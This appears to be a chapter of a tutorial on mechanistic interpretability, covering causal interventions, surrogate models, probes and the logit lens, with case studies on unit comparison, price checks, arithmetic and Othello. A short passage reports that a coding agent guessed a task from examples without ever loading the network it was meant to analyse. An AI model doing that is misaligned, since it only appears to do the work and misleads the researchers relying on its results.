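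By the end of training the model made almost no errors, but the line-1 shortcut was still there, though the line-2 shortcut had faded. The researchers took each program, changed its starting digit to make a source input, and swapped states between the two runs. For programs with the answer on line 1, swapping the state at the final token near the start of the network changed the answer to the new digit over 80% of the time, from the middle phase of training to the end. The chain-following mechanism had developed on top of the shortcut and overrode it where necessary.

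An error table for the final model would have missed the line-1 shortcut, because a shortcut that operates only where it gives the right answer causes no errors. If earlier versions of the model are available, their errors are also worth reading, but only as suggestions, since the line-2 shortcut would have been a wrong account of the final model.

### Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) covers every step from an accuracy table to a causal experiment. In the task, the model has to name the larger of two quantities. Comparing only the numbers gives the wrong answer for 110 cm and 1.2 m, because 1.2 m is longer. The main results are for Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on lengths in millimetres, centimetres, metres and kilometres.

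They needed a measure of how close a comparison is. If r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers and s₁ and s₂ the sizes of their units in metres, the margin is

$$\text{margin} = \underbrace{(\log r_1 - \log r_2)}_{\text{number difference}} + \underbrace{(\log s_1 - \log s_2)}_{\text{unit difference}}$$

with logarithms to base 10. A positive margin means that the first quantity is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m the number difference is 1.96 and the unit difference is −2, so the margin is −0.04. The second length is larger, but only just.

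Sasaki and colleagues sorted 5,000 comparisons by margin into 18 bins of 277 or 278 each, with narrower bins near zero. Accuracy was high when the margin was large in either direction and dropped sharply near zero, where the right answer switches from one quantity to the other. Asking for the smaller quantity instead of the larger, or writing "cm" instead of "centimeter", tended to lower accuracy, but the drop near zero remained. It also appeared in six other models and with imperial lengths, masses and mixtures of metric and imperial units.

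Errors near the boundary fit at least two accounts. The model may convert both lengths to a common scale, with some noise, and compare them. Or it may skip the conversion and weigh rough cues such as "the left number is larger" and "the right unit is larger", which favour opposite answers in close cases.

Accuracy alone can't always separate these accounts. In the pairs 110 cm vs. 1.2 m and 130 cm vs. 1.2 m, the left side has the larger number and the right side the larger unit. A model that compares only the numbers picks the left side as longer both times and gets one right. A model that converts units noisily may also get about half of such pairs right, but it should pick 130 cm more readily than 110 cm.

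The researchers also made a grid of accuracy by number difference and unit difference, with 200 comparisons in each cell. The errors clustered where the two differences cancelled out. This restates the first result, because the two differences add up to the margin, so the margin is close to zero where they cancel. The pattern is therefore not additional evidence for conflicting cues.

### Predicting the model's answers, right and wrong

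To distinguish between the accounts, Sasaki and colleagues built surrogate models, which are simple statistical models that predict what the network does, including its mistakes. These models predicted the network's lean, which is the average log-probability per token that the network assigns to the left quantity as the answer, minus the same figure for the right quantity. A lean of zero means the network favours neither answer.

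Each surrogate is a linear regression (with a penalty on large weights) on one set of candidate cues. The researchers fitted it on 20,000 comparisons, chose the strength of the penalty on 1,000 and tested it on another 5,000. Their cues ranged from the exact margin to surface features such as which units appear in the question. One of the smallest surrogates uses only two signs:

$$\text{predicted lean} = a + b \cdot \text{sign(number difference)} + c \cdot \text{sign(unit difference)}$$

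It takes into account which side has the larger number and which has the larger unit, and ignores how much larger they are. The score is the R² on the test data,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum(\text{actual lean} - \text{predicted lean})^2}{\sum(\text{actual lean} - \text{average lean})^2}$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. It can be negative. The researchers also scored the boundary items separately. These have a margin between −0.2 and 0.2, which means that the larger length is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

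| Cues in the surrogate | R², all items | R², boundary items |
|---|---|---|
| Exact margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Number and unit difference, exact size | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Number and unit difference, sign only | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Number and unit difference, in coarse steps | 0.836 | 0.749 |
| All rough cues together | 0.886 | 0.687 |

Two signs predict the model's lean on close comparisons well, while the exact margin, which determines the right answer, hardly predicts it at all. This does not settle which variable matters, because a surrogate also assumes a shape for each variable's effect. The exact margin enters as a straight line, and the signs enter as steps.

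A made-up example shows how much the shape matters. Suppose a model converts every length perfectly and always leans towards the correct answer by the same amount, +1 for left and −1 for right, and the margins are spread evenly between −6 and 6. The best straight line predicts a lean of 0.25 times the margin, and its R² is 0.75. On boundary items, the line predicts leans between −0.05 and 0.05, but the actual lean is always +1 or −1, so the R² there is only about 0.05. This model converts perfectly, yet its two scores for the margin would be almost the same as Qwen's, so the 0.022 is not evidence that Qwen doesn't convert units.

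A like-for-like comparison would set the two signs against the sign of the margin, but none of the 34 surrogates uses that. When both sides use exact sizes, splitting the margin into its number and unit parts raises the score only from 0.690 to 0.712, and from 0.022 to 0.063 at the boundary. Coarse steps alone don't produce the gain either, since a surrogate with coarse steps in each length on a common scale scores 0.713, and 0.027 at the boundary. The high scores require both the split into numbers and units and the coarse steps.

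When the two units in a boundary item are the same, as in 110 cm and 120 cm, the sign of the number difference gives the right answer. When they differ, the larger number is always on the side with the smaller unit, because these metric units are at least a factor of 10 apart. The two signs then oppose each other, and if b and c are about equal, the surrogate predicts almost no lean. So the signs could score 0.763 either because Qwen always goes with the larger number in close cases, or because it is confident about 110 cm and 120 cm but undecided about 110 cm and 1.2 m.

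The single-sign surrogates point towards the second possibility. On boundary items, the sign of the number difference alone scores −0.195 and the sign of the unit difference alone scores −0.503. If one cue usually decided the close cases, its surrogate should do better than the average, but both do worse.

The lack of a clear lean could come from two cues of similar weight cancelling out. It could also arise if Qwen converts units only when they differ, and the conversion makes its answer less certain. The result is evidence against any account in which the lean depends only on the margin. Since 1.2 m is 120 cm, the two comparisons in the example have the same margin, so Qwen would lean equally in both under such an account. An easy next step would be to score the boundary items with different units separately from the rest, which would show how much of the 0.763 comes from pairs that need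 no conversion.

Qwen must use some information about size, because the two signs alone can't distinguish 110 mm against 100 km from 9,000 cm against 0.01 m. In both comparisons, the left side has the larger number and the smaller unit, but the correct answers are opposite. Qwen would normally get both right because they are so far from the boundary.

The result also depends on the units:

| Units | Margin, all items | Signs, all items | Margin, boundary | Signs, boundary |
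|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric length | 0.690 | 0.817 | 0.022 | 0.763 |
| Imperial length | 0.647 | 0.810 | 0.021 | 0.710 |
| Metric mass | 0.512 | 0.724 | 0.016 | 0.723 |
| Mixed mass | 0.675 | 0.785 | 0.010 | 0.635 |
| Mixed length | 0.777 | 0.703 | −0.057 | −0.060 |

When metric and imperial lengths are mixed, the signs do worse than the exact margin. A plausible reason is that a metre is only 9% longer than a yard, but the sign of the unit difference is the same as for a kilometre and a millimetre. Coarse steps, which take some account of size, score 0.851 on all the mixed lengths and 0.303 at the boundary. The signs explain the model well in four of the five unit settings, although Sasaki and colleagues say that both the signs and the steps do so across settings.

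### What the swaps add

The researchers then ran interchange interventions with DAS, the method that learns which subspace of a site to swap. Their account has two intermediate variables, the number difference and the unit difference, and each swap takes their values from two different source inputs.

Suppose the first source is 300 cm against 2 m, with a number difference of 2.18, and the second is 5 cm against 7 m, with a unit difference of −2. The sum is 0.18, which is positive, so under this account the network should name the left quantity of the base input. If the base is 110 cm against 1.2 m, a successful swap makes the network answer "110 cm".

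They trained on 20,000 such swaps and tested on 1,000 others. Half the swaps were supposed to change the answer and half to leave it unchanged, so chance was 0.5. Swaps worked best at the last token of the second unit, the first position at which a left-to-right model has read both quantities in full. In three training runs, the IIA there was 0.876 to 0.883 in layer 8 and 0.917 to 0.955 in layer 20.

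They compared this account with three rivals at the same position:

- the left length and the right length, each on a common scale
- the two numbers and the two unit sizes, as four separate variables
- the number difference and the two unit sizes

All three beat chance but scored below the original account in every layer reported. The order was the same for other models and unit settings, and when the researchers varied the total size of the swapped subspaces from 256 to 2,048 dimensions.

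This is good evidence, but it supports only part of the paper's conclusion. The account that wins has the network add the number difference to the unit difference and check whether the sum is positive. That sum is the exact margin. The rival with two lengths computes the same thing with the terms grouped differently:

$$(\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2) = (\log r_1 + \log s_1) - (\log r_2 + \log s_2)$$

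All four accounts in the comparison are programs that always give the correct answer. The experiment is like testing whether a network that adds a, b and c computes a + b or b + c first. It supports the claim that Qwen compares numbers with numbers and units with units before it combines the two. It doesn't test whether Qwen combines them crudely, because the exact sum determined which answer DAS counted as correct.

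The evidence for a crude combination comes mainly from the surrogates and is subject to the reservations above. A direct test would train and score the swaps against a program that adds rough cues, and compare that program with the exact sum on inputs where the two give different answers. Meanwhile, the failed swaps are worth analysing in the same way as the model's original errors. If they cluster where the predicted sum is close to zero, that would be evidence against exact addition, though noise would produce the same pattern.

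The choice of site may also have helped the winning account. The researchers chose the last token of the second unit using a map of positions for their own two variables. A network that converted the left length to a common scale could finish by the end of the first unit, about ten tokens earlier, and might not keep that length in an easily swapped form. The rival accounts might do better at other positions.

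Sasaki and colleagues write that neither method uniquely identifies the mechanism. They also limit the claim to models that answer immediately. When they gave 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm to a version of Qwen that reasons in text before answering, it converted the first length to 45.97 mm and chose correctly.

### Errors in reading the input or writing the answer

A wrong answer can be a clue to the model's intermediate computation, but it can also come from how the model receives the input or produces the answer. To separate these sources of error, *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) divides a model's run into stages: the system splits the text into tokens, computes scores for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

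Boman calls a system sensitive at a stage if changing something at that stage changes the error rate:

$$\Delta = \text{error rate before the change} - \text{error rate after the change}$$

Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 sums wrong, but only 18 wrong when the digits have spaces between them. The error rate falls by Δ = 0.12, so the model is sensitive to how the numbers are written. This doesn't show that tokenization caused the 12 additional errors, because the spaces also change the input to every later stage, and easier input may make up for a weakness in the computation. Boman warns against reading a positive Δ as proof of a single cause.

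He lists four kinds of change, which for 147 + 255 could look like this:

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | Present 147 as three one-digit tokens instead of one token |
| Internal computation | Swap the state at one layer and position |
| Choice of the next token | Keep the scores, but allow only digits |
| Text written so far | Supply a correct or an incorrect first digit |

The last row is a check on the lookahead account. If the model's only problem is having to choose the hundreds digit too early, it should continue correctly with 02 when given the 4. If it writes 92 instead, it also has a problem with the carry from the ones.

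Boman's paper contains definitions and hypotheses but no experiments, though some of the studies above already include checks of this type. Sasaki and colleagues tested both Qwen, which splits numbers into single digits, and Olmo, which splits them mostly into groups of three. Both model families show the dip at the boundary, so the dip probably doesn't come from how the model splits numbers. Averaging the log-probability over each answer's tokens also reduces the effect of differences in answer length.

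Such a check was more urgent for the lookahead account, because Llama-3 writes a three-digit answer as a single token and so never produces the hundreds digit before the others. Baeumel and colleagues therefore gave it six-digit numbers, for which it writes the answer as two tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the hundreds digits add up to 9 and the carry starts in the tens. Llama's accuracy on the thousands digit fell sharply on sums like this, but was high when the carry started in the hundreds. It has the same weakness as Mistral and Gemma, even though it writes three digits at a time.

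## Writing rival accounts of what is computed

An account's score is hard to interpret without other accounts' scores to compare it with. In *Interpretability at Scale*, a 2023 study of the language model Alpaca, one account reached an IIA of 0.72 on a task that the model got right 85% of the time. The paper rejects that account because two others for the same task scored 0.86 and 0.90. Someone who had tested only the first account might have called it a partial success.

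The geologist Thomas Chamberlin warned in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890) that scientists who hold a single theory grow fond of it and start to see only what fits, so he advised them to consider several at once. The biophysicist John Platt added in *Strong Inference* (1964) that each experiment should have possible results that would exclude at least one of the theories.

Rival accounts matter even more with DAS because it trains on the predictions of the account being tested, which inflates every account's score. A fair comparison is therefore between the scores of rival accounts, each obtained with this training.

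### Where candidates come from

The obvious source is the algorithm taught at school. For a sum of three-digit numbers such as 147 + 255, let a1, a10 and a100 be the digits of the first number and b1, b10 and b100 those of the second. The school method has two intermediate variables, the carries:

    c1  = 1 if a1 + b1 >= 10, else 0
    c10 = 1 if a10 + b10 + c1 >= 10, else 0
    hundreds = a100 + b100 + c10

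Errors suggest shortcuts. The one-column lookahead account from Baeumel and colleagues drops c1 from the second line:

    c10 = 1 if a10 + b10 >= 10, 0 if a10 + b10 <= 8, a guess if it is 9

The rough cues that Sasaki and colleagues used for comparing lengths can go into the same format.

Earlier papers can suggest further accounts to test. Levy and Geva's evidence that Llama 3 8B represents numbers digit by digit is a reason to write programs that use digits instead of whole values. But published descriptions can be incomplete. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention component) in the small model Pythia-160M. An earlier paper had called it a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. On 150 passages of ordinary text, the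 previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

The model's architecture rules out some candidate accounts. No site before the second number can hold c1, and a model that writes its answer from left to right can't write the ones digit first and pass the carry leftwards. A program with 100 steps, each depending on the one before, also won't fit into 32 layers unless the network merges some of the steps.

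The list should also include an account with no intermediate variable at all:

    answer = table[a, b]

A language model could easily memorise the table for one-digit sums, which has 100 entries, but the account is much less plausible for three-digit sums, where the table has 810,000. The account predicts that a swap can transfer the source's numbers or its finished answer, but never a partial result.

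### From a program to an account

A program also needs a claim about where the network holds its variables. Li and colleagues write the program as $\mathcal{H}$ (high-level) and the network as $\mathcal{L}$ (low-level). Each variable X has a pair $(\pi_X, \tau_X)$, where $\pi_X$ lists the parts of the network that are supposed to hold X and $\tau_X$ translates their state into a value of X. For the carry c1, $\pi$ might be 20 directions of the vector at the last token in layer 15, and $\tau$ a rule that turns the vector's coordinates along those directions into 0 or 1.

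Writing down $\tau$ forces the researcher to say which values the variable can take. It also shows when two accounts differ only in their variable names and testing both would be pointless.

The program can leave out parts of the computation. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues use a variable that holds the position of the right answer, a number from 1 to 4. The program gets this number from a lookup table, so it doesn't specify how the model finds the right answer, only that the model computes the position before it retrieves the letter.

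### Four accounts of how Alpaca checks a price

By 2023, researchers had used interchange interventions mainly on small networks trained for one task. *Interpretability at Scale* aimed to apply them to a general-purpose model, Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The team tried maths, logic, question answering and code tasks on several open models, but the models mostly couldn't do them. Easier tasks, such as checking whether a price is above $2.50, had no intermediate step to look for.

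The task is a price check. The prompt tells Alpaca to say yes only if an item costs between two amounts, for example 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gives a price. With those bounds, the right answer is Yes for 3.50 and No for 9.50. All amounts were between 0.00 and 9.99 dollars, and the two bounds were 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart because Alpaca made too many mistakes when the gap was smaller or larger. Its accuracy was 85%, which the paper calls near-perfect, though that description is too strong.

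The researchers then wrote four programs, each of which solves the task without error:

    Left boundary
        above_low = (price > low)
        answer = Yes if above_low and price < high, else No

    Left and right boundary
        above_low  = (price > low)
        below_high = (price < high)
        answer = Yes if above_low and below_high, else No

    Midpoint distance
        midpoint = (low + high) / 2
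        answer = Yes if |price − midpoint| <= (high − low) / 2, else No

    Bracket identity
        bracket = (low, high)
        answer = Yes if price is inside bracket, else No

One of the paper's own pairs of inputs shows how they differ. The base has a price of 1.50 and bounds of 2.50 and 7.50. The source has a price of 9.50 and bounds of 3.50 and 8.50. The right answer to both is No. What the model should say after a swap depends on what the swapped site holds:

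| The site holds | Calculation after the swap | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | True from the source, and 1.50 < 7.50 | Yes |
| Whether the price is below the upper bound | False from the source | No |
| The midpoint | 1.50 is 4.50 away from 6.00, and the limit is 2.50 | No |
| The bracket | 1.50 is not between 3.50 and 8.50 | No |
| The price itself | 9.50 is not between 2.50 and 7.50 | No |
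| The finished answer | No from the source | No |

Swapping a value between two inputs that both have the answer No produces a Yes only if that value is the comparison with the lower bound. A single Yes could also come from a swap that pushes the model towards saying yes, so the researchers used many pairs, 20,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. They searched seven layers, at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt, and reported the best of three runs for each account.

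To see what a meaningless subspace would score, they also ran swaps with random rotations. The last column below places each score on a scale where 0 is the random rotation and 1 is Alpaca's own accuracy of 0.85:

| Account | Best IIA | Random rotation | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | about 0.50 | 1.1 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | about 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Midpoint distance | 0.70 | about 0.60 | 0.4 |
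| Bracket identity | 0.72 | about 0.60 | 0.5 |

(A score can exceed Alpaca's accuracy because a swap sometimes replaces a faulty state with a good one.)

The gap between winners and losers is wider on this scale than in the raw scores, but the losers still score well above zero. A site that holds the finished answer could account for part of the losers' scores, because the source's answer will often match the program's prediction by coincidence.

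The accounts also differed in where their scores were high. For the two boundary accounts, the scores peaked in layer 10, one or two tokens after the price, dropped at the next four tokens, and rose again at the final token in later layers. One would expect this pattern if the model made the comparison once and copied the result to where it writes the answer. The scores of the other two accounts were spread over all positions.

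The two winning programs are compatible, since both contain `above_low` and the second adds a variable to the first. The difference between 0.90 and 0.86 therefore doesn't favour either one, especially since the researchers found that placing two variables at once is harder and lowers scores slightly. The experiment compared two families of programs, one that checks the price against each bound and one that first combines the bounds.

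The choice of sites may have favoured the first family. The midpoint and the bracket depend only on the two bounds, which come before the price. Alpaca could hold either one at the tokens of the upper bound, where the researchers didn't look. The only earlier site they tested was the token just before the price, a control where they expected to find nothing. That expectation is right for `above_low`, which depends on the price, but not for the midpoint. The low scores show that Alpaca doesn't carry the midpoint forward in an easily swapped form once it starts reading the price.

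None of the four programs ever makes a mistake, so none explains why Alpaca gets 15% of prices wrong. On 1,000 inputs that Alpaca got wrong, the account with both boundaries still reached an IIA of 0.71, against 0.88 on inputs that it got right. The researchers suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism in both cases and narrowly misses the right output. A fifth program could represent this idea by making the comparison with each boundary slightly noisy. It would predict that errors cluster near the boundaries, which can be checked from Alpaca's inputs and outputs alone.

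### A carry that may not be there

The price check had a natural algorithm, and Alpaca seems to use something close to it. For two-digit addition the natural algorithm is the school method, and Mueller and colleagues made its carry a target in their benchmark:

    carry = 1 if a1 + b1 >= 10, else 0
    tens  = a10 + b10 + carry
    ones  = (a1 + b1) mod 10

Here "tens" can be a two-digit number, as in 95 + 17 = 112, where it is 11. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, replacing the base's carry with the source's changes it from 1 to 0, and the program answers 32 instead of 42.

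These are the best scores over all layers:

| What the researchers swapped | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| A subspace found by DAS | 35% | 65% |
| A learned selection of neurons | 43% | 58% |
| The whole vector | 35% | 45% |

Mueller and colleagues describe the results for Gemma as chance and those for Llama as "only faint signs of success". We can roughly check this using their mix of inputs. Half the pairs are random, and the carry stays the same in about half of those. The other half are pairs such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, where only the carry and the ones digits differ. (They write that the carry stays the same in these pairs, but 7 + 5 carries and 1 + 1 doesn't.) A swap with no effect would be right on half the random pairs and none of the others, which is 25% overall.

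A swap that transfers the source's finished answer would score higher. When the carry from 11 + 71 is swapped into 17 + 75, the program answers 82, which is also the answer to 11 + 71. If all the designed pairs are like this, copying the source's answer scores about 50%. Llama's 65% is therefore some evidence of a carry, though weaker than it looks, and the whole-vector score of 45% is no evidence of one.

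The methods can find a variable in these models if it exists. On the colour questions, DAS located the position of the right answer, with best scores of 93% in Gemma and 91% in Llama.

Mueller and colleagues concede that the models may have no carry variable, or may have one in a form that no linear subspace captures. The second explanation is possible, but testing it needs stricter controls, because allowing the search more shapes makes it easier to fit any program to any network. The researchers also looked at only two positions, the last token and the last token of the second number.

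### Many small rules in place of one algorithm

A model can add correctly without computing a carry. Suppose it has one rule that supports all answers between 85 and 95 when the rough sizes of the two numbers put their sum in that range, and another that supports all answers ending in 1 when the last digits are 7 and 4. For 27 + 64, only 91 has support from both, so the model gets the tens digit right without representing whether there was a carry.

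Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models do arithmetic roughly like this, with what they call a "bag of heuristics". As a program, the account looks like this:

    fires_i  = 1 if the two numbers fit pattern i, else 0
    score(n) = sum over all rules i of fires_i × support_i(n)
    answer   = the number n with the highest score

It has thousands of intermediate variables, one for each rule, and none of them is a step that the others wait for.

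"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" covers four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems such as 226 − 68. Swapping internal states between problems identified the parts of the network that accounted for 96% of the model's performance. A probe could read the answer at the final position from layer 16 onwards, so the analysis focused on the MLPs from that layer on. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the right answers.

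The researchers plotted how strongly each of these neurons fired for every pair of numbers. Many plots showed a pattern that a person can name. One neuron in layer 24 fires for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to one of the two inputs, for example when it is even. The researchers listed such patterns and wrote a procedure to match neurons to them. It matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation.

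The knock-out experiments are stronger evidence than the 91%, because the researchers drew up the list after looking at the neurons, and a longer list would match more of them. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on problems that fit the type, and by less on problems that didn't. Switching off neurons from several types that fit a particular problem lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number from types that didn't.

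The account explains the model's errors less well. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it failed because too few rules applied. The neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly lower on those problems, but this explains the failures only weakly. Because the account specifies which numbers each neuron supports, a stricter test would check whether it predicts which wrong answer appears after a knock-out, as well as the loss of the right one.

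These results fit the faint carry in Llama-3.1, a close relative of Llama3-8B. They provide little evidence about Gemma, which splits numbers into single digits. Nikankin and colleagues warn that such models may work differently, because the methods people use for arithmetic depend on separating the digits.

### Who decides what counts as a variable

All these accounts, even the successful ones, share a more basic problem, because causal methods need well-defined variables to start with and can't supply them. In epidemiology, for example, the question of whether obesity causes death has no definite answer until someone specifies how people's weight would change, since diet, surgery and illness have different effects. Likewise, the claim that an attention head makes a model truthful has no definite meaning until someone defines "truthful". The researcher chooses the definition by judgment,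 and every formal test then relies on that definition without testing it.

Nikankin and colleagues list as a limitation that their types of rule are ones people can recognise. Mueller and colleagues note that a model's concepts may not match those people use for the same task.

The usual remedy is to publish definitions that other people can check. Researchers describe each variable in plain language, label a sample of examples by hand, and release the labelling procedure with the code. A language model can then apply the definition to more text, as long as people audit a sample of its labels. Published definitions are useful even for arithmetic. Mueller and colleagues state that the carry is 1 if the ones digits add up to more than 10. Taken literally, this rule gives 14 + 26 = 30. The mistake is probably only in the text and doesn't affect the experiments, but readers can catch it only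 because the rule was published.

Researchers can answer the stronger claim that only human judgment can validate a choice of variables by comparing rival sets of variables on swaps that played no part in the search. In the Alpaca study, they trained DAS on the left-boundary account with bounds of $5.49 and $8.49, then tested the same subspace with bounds of $2.51 and $5.51. The IIA was 0.94 with the original bounds and 0.95 with the new ones. For the account with both boundaries, the IIA dropped only from 0.86 to 0.83 when they put irrelevant sentences before the prompt or asked for True and False instead of Yes and No.

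The same checks exposed a false match. In a version of LLaMA with random weights, which can't do the task, DAS found subspaces with an IIA of up to 69%, slightly above the 66% for always predicting the most common answer. The score fell to zero on all the new conditions, so the match could be rejected without judging what the variable meant.

Held-out swaps can only rank the definitions that someone has written, on inputs that someone has chosen. This matters little for `above_low`, because its definition is a line of arithmetic and two people will label every input the same way. It matters more for politeness, where one definition could predict a model's behaviour better than another in a swap experiment and still describe something that few people would call politeness. This problem is greatest for variables with everyday names, which are the ones that need hand-labelled examples.

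The short talk *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction* compares the task with understanding the weather, where people group many small variables into a few large ones. A hurricane is one such grouping, and forecasters use it because it helps them predict what happens next.

### Accounts proposed by AI agents

AI agents can propose more candidate accounts. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, so the correct explanations were known. Its system, HyVE, receives the parts of the network that matter, 163 in total. For each part, the agent records what the part does, proposes a hypothesis, and writes and runs a causal test. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries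 again, up to three times.

The researchers ran HyVE with four language models:

| Model | Right type of role for each part | Right description of the task | Quality of test plans (0 to 2) | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 1.71 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 1.24 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 1.41 | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 0.71 | 62% |

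The models were better at proposing hypotheses than at testing them. On a subset of 17 parts, human raters gave the first three models an average of 1.94 out of 2 for basing their hypotheses on what they had observed. The test plans often missed part of the hypothesis, or the code failed. Without HyVE's fixed steps, a general coding agent ran a causal test in only 15 of 31 cases. In four cases it guessed the task from the examples and never loaded the network.

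HyVE considers one hypothesis at a time, whereas the agent that Haklay and colleagues built on Claude Opus 4.1 writes three to five rival hypotheses in every round before it chooses its next experiments. On six published analyses, the agent did no better overall than the same model given one fixed batch of results and asked for a single answer. This is weak evidence against writing rivals, because Claude could recite at least one of the six published explanations from memory, down to individual attention heads, when the researchers asked it directly. Either version may therefore have recalled some of what it was meant to work out.

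*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) finds a similar imbalance in agents that search a network for features representing a given concept. The agents write informative test sentences, including counterexamples that rule out simple word matching, but struggle to identify which features change the model's output.

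## Finding where a variable might be held

An account assigns each variable in its program to a site, and the sites have to be in a workable order. The first step in choosing them needs no computation, because the way information moves through a transformer rules out many sites.

### What order and position rule out

A site can hold a variable only if the model has already read everything the variable depends on. Take the prompt "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m? The answer is" and a model such as Qwen, which reads numbers digit by digit:

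| Variable | First token at which it can be settled |
|---|---|
| The left number, 110 | "cm" (until then, another digit could follow) |
| The left length, 1.10 m | "cm" |
| Which number is larger | The decimal point in "1.2" |
| Which unit is larger | "m" |
| Which length is larger | "m" |

The model cannot compare the two lengths until it reaches the "m". At the "2" it may predict which unit comes next, but 1.2 mm and 1.2 km would lead to opposite answers.

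These limits depend on the wording of the prompt. Sasaki and colleagues also used templates of the form "Between 110 cm and 1.2 m, which is larger?", where the text up to the "m" doesn't specify whether to name the larger or the smaller length. That site can therefore hold the comparison but not the finished answer, whereas in the first wording it can hold both.

A variable also has to exist before the layer that uses it. Suppose the left length first appears at "cm" in layer 12. The attention component of layer 13 is the first that can move it to the "m", so no comparison based on it can appear there earlier. Layer 14 is the first that can pass the result to the last token. A swap can also come too late. If the model reads the left length from "cm" only in layer 13, a swap at "cm" in layer 20 changes nothing, even if the length is still there. An account that names the right token but a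 layer that is too early or too late will fail its test.

### Decoding a state into words

The tool that needs the least compute is the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It converts a state from a middle layer into scores for the next token, which the model itself does only after its last layer. One ordinary run supplies the states for every layer and position.

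*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the logit lens on two-step questions. By layer 5, the intermediate answer had a high probability at the token for the first step. After that layer, the final answer became more probable at the token for the second step. The paper conjectures from this that the layer-5 state holds the intermediate answer. The logit lens can't support a much stronger claim.

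The logit lens only works for variables that can be expressed as a word, which rules out a number difference of 1.96. Early layers may also hold a variable in a form that the final conversion can't translate. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, found names in early layers that were not yet among the logit lens's top tokens. Failing to find a variable with the logit lens is therefore weak evidence that it is absent.

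Biran and colleagues found the names with Patchscopes, a method that uses the model to put the state into words. In a second run, the researcher gives the model a short list of entries such as "Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation", ending in a placeholder "x". The researcher replaces the state at the "x" with the one they want to read, and the model continues the text. This takes more computation. Biran and colleagues inserted each layer's state at every layer of the second run and sampled three texts each time, which is 4,800 texts for one token of one question in a 40-layer model.

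The second run can also do some of the computation. If a state represents only the song "Imagine", the remaining layers of the second run may retrieve the singer and output "John Lennon", even though the original run had not yet retrieved the singer at that point.

### Why a probe can read an unused variable

When no word names a variable, researchers can look for it with probes, as Levy and Geva did for digits. They train each probe on states from one site, labelled with the variable's true value. This requires only one run of the network per input, but a separate probe for every site.

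High probe accuracy shows that the state contains enough information to compute the variable, but the probe may be computing it rather than the network. If a state holds a along one direction and b along another, a linear probe can add the two and return a + b perfectly, even if the network never adds them.

This is a serious problem for the lengths. Suppose the state at the "m" holds the logarithms of the two numbers and of the two unit sizes along four separate directions. On a log scale, the left length, the right length, the number difference and the unit difference are each a sum or difference of two of these logarithms. Linear probes would decode all four of these quantities equally well, so they couldn't distinguish a network that converts units from one that doesn't.

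A network may also compute a variable for a purpose other than producing the final answer. Language models learn to predict the next token at every position, and after "110 cm or 1.2" the first length helps to predict the next unit. A probe could therefore find that length at the "2" even if the model never uses it from that position to produce the final answer.

A failed probe is just as hard to interpret, because the network may lack the variable or the researcher may have defined it badly.

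### Othello: from "black or white" to "mine or yours"

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. Each move must enclose at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the enclosed discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games. Its input was only lists of squares such as "A4", without the state of the board, and it had to predict legal next moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

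The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4%. Probes with a hidden layer, which can learn more complicated relations, reduced this to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the same network and changed the labels. A square now counted as "mine" if it held a disc of the player to move, and "yours" if it held the opponent's. These are the best accuracies they report:

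| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra shows why the first probe fails. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when m × t = +1. A linear probe can add m and t but not multiply them, so it can tell which squares are occupied and must more or less guess the colour. Averaged over a game, about 53% of the squares are occupied, so such a probe should score about 47% + 53%/2, or 74%. (A probe trained only on Black's turns would have succeeded with the old labels, because "mine" and "black" are then the same thing.)

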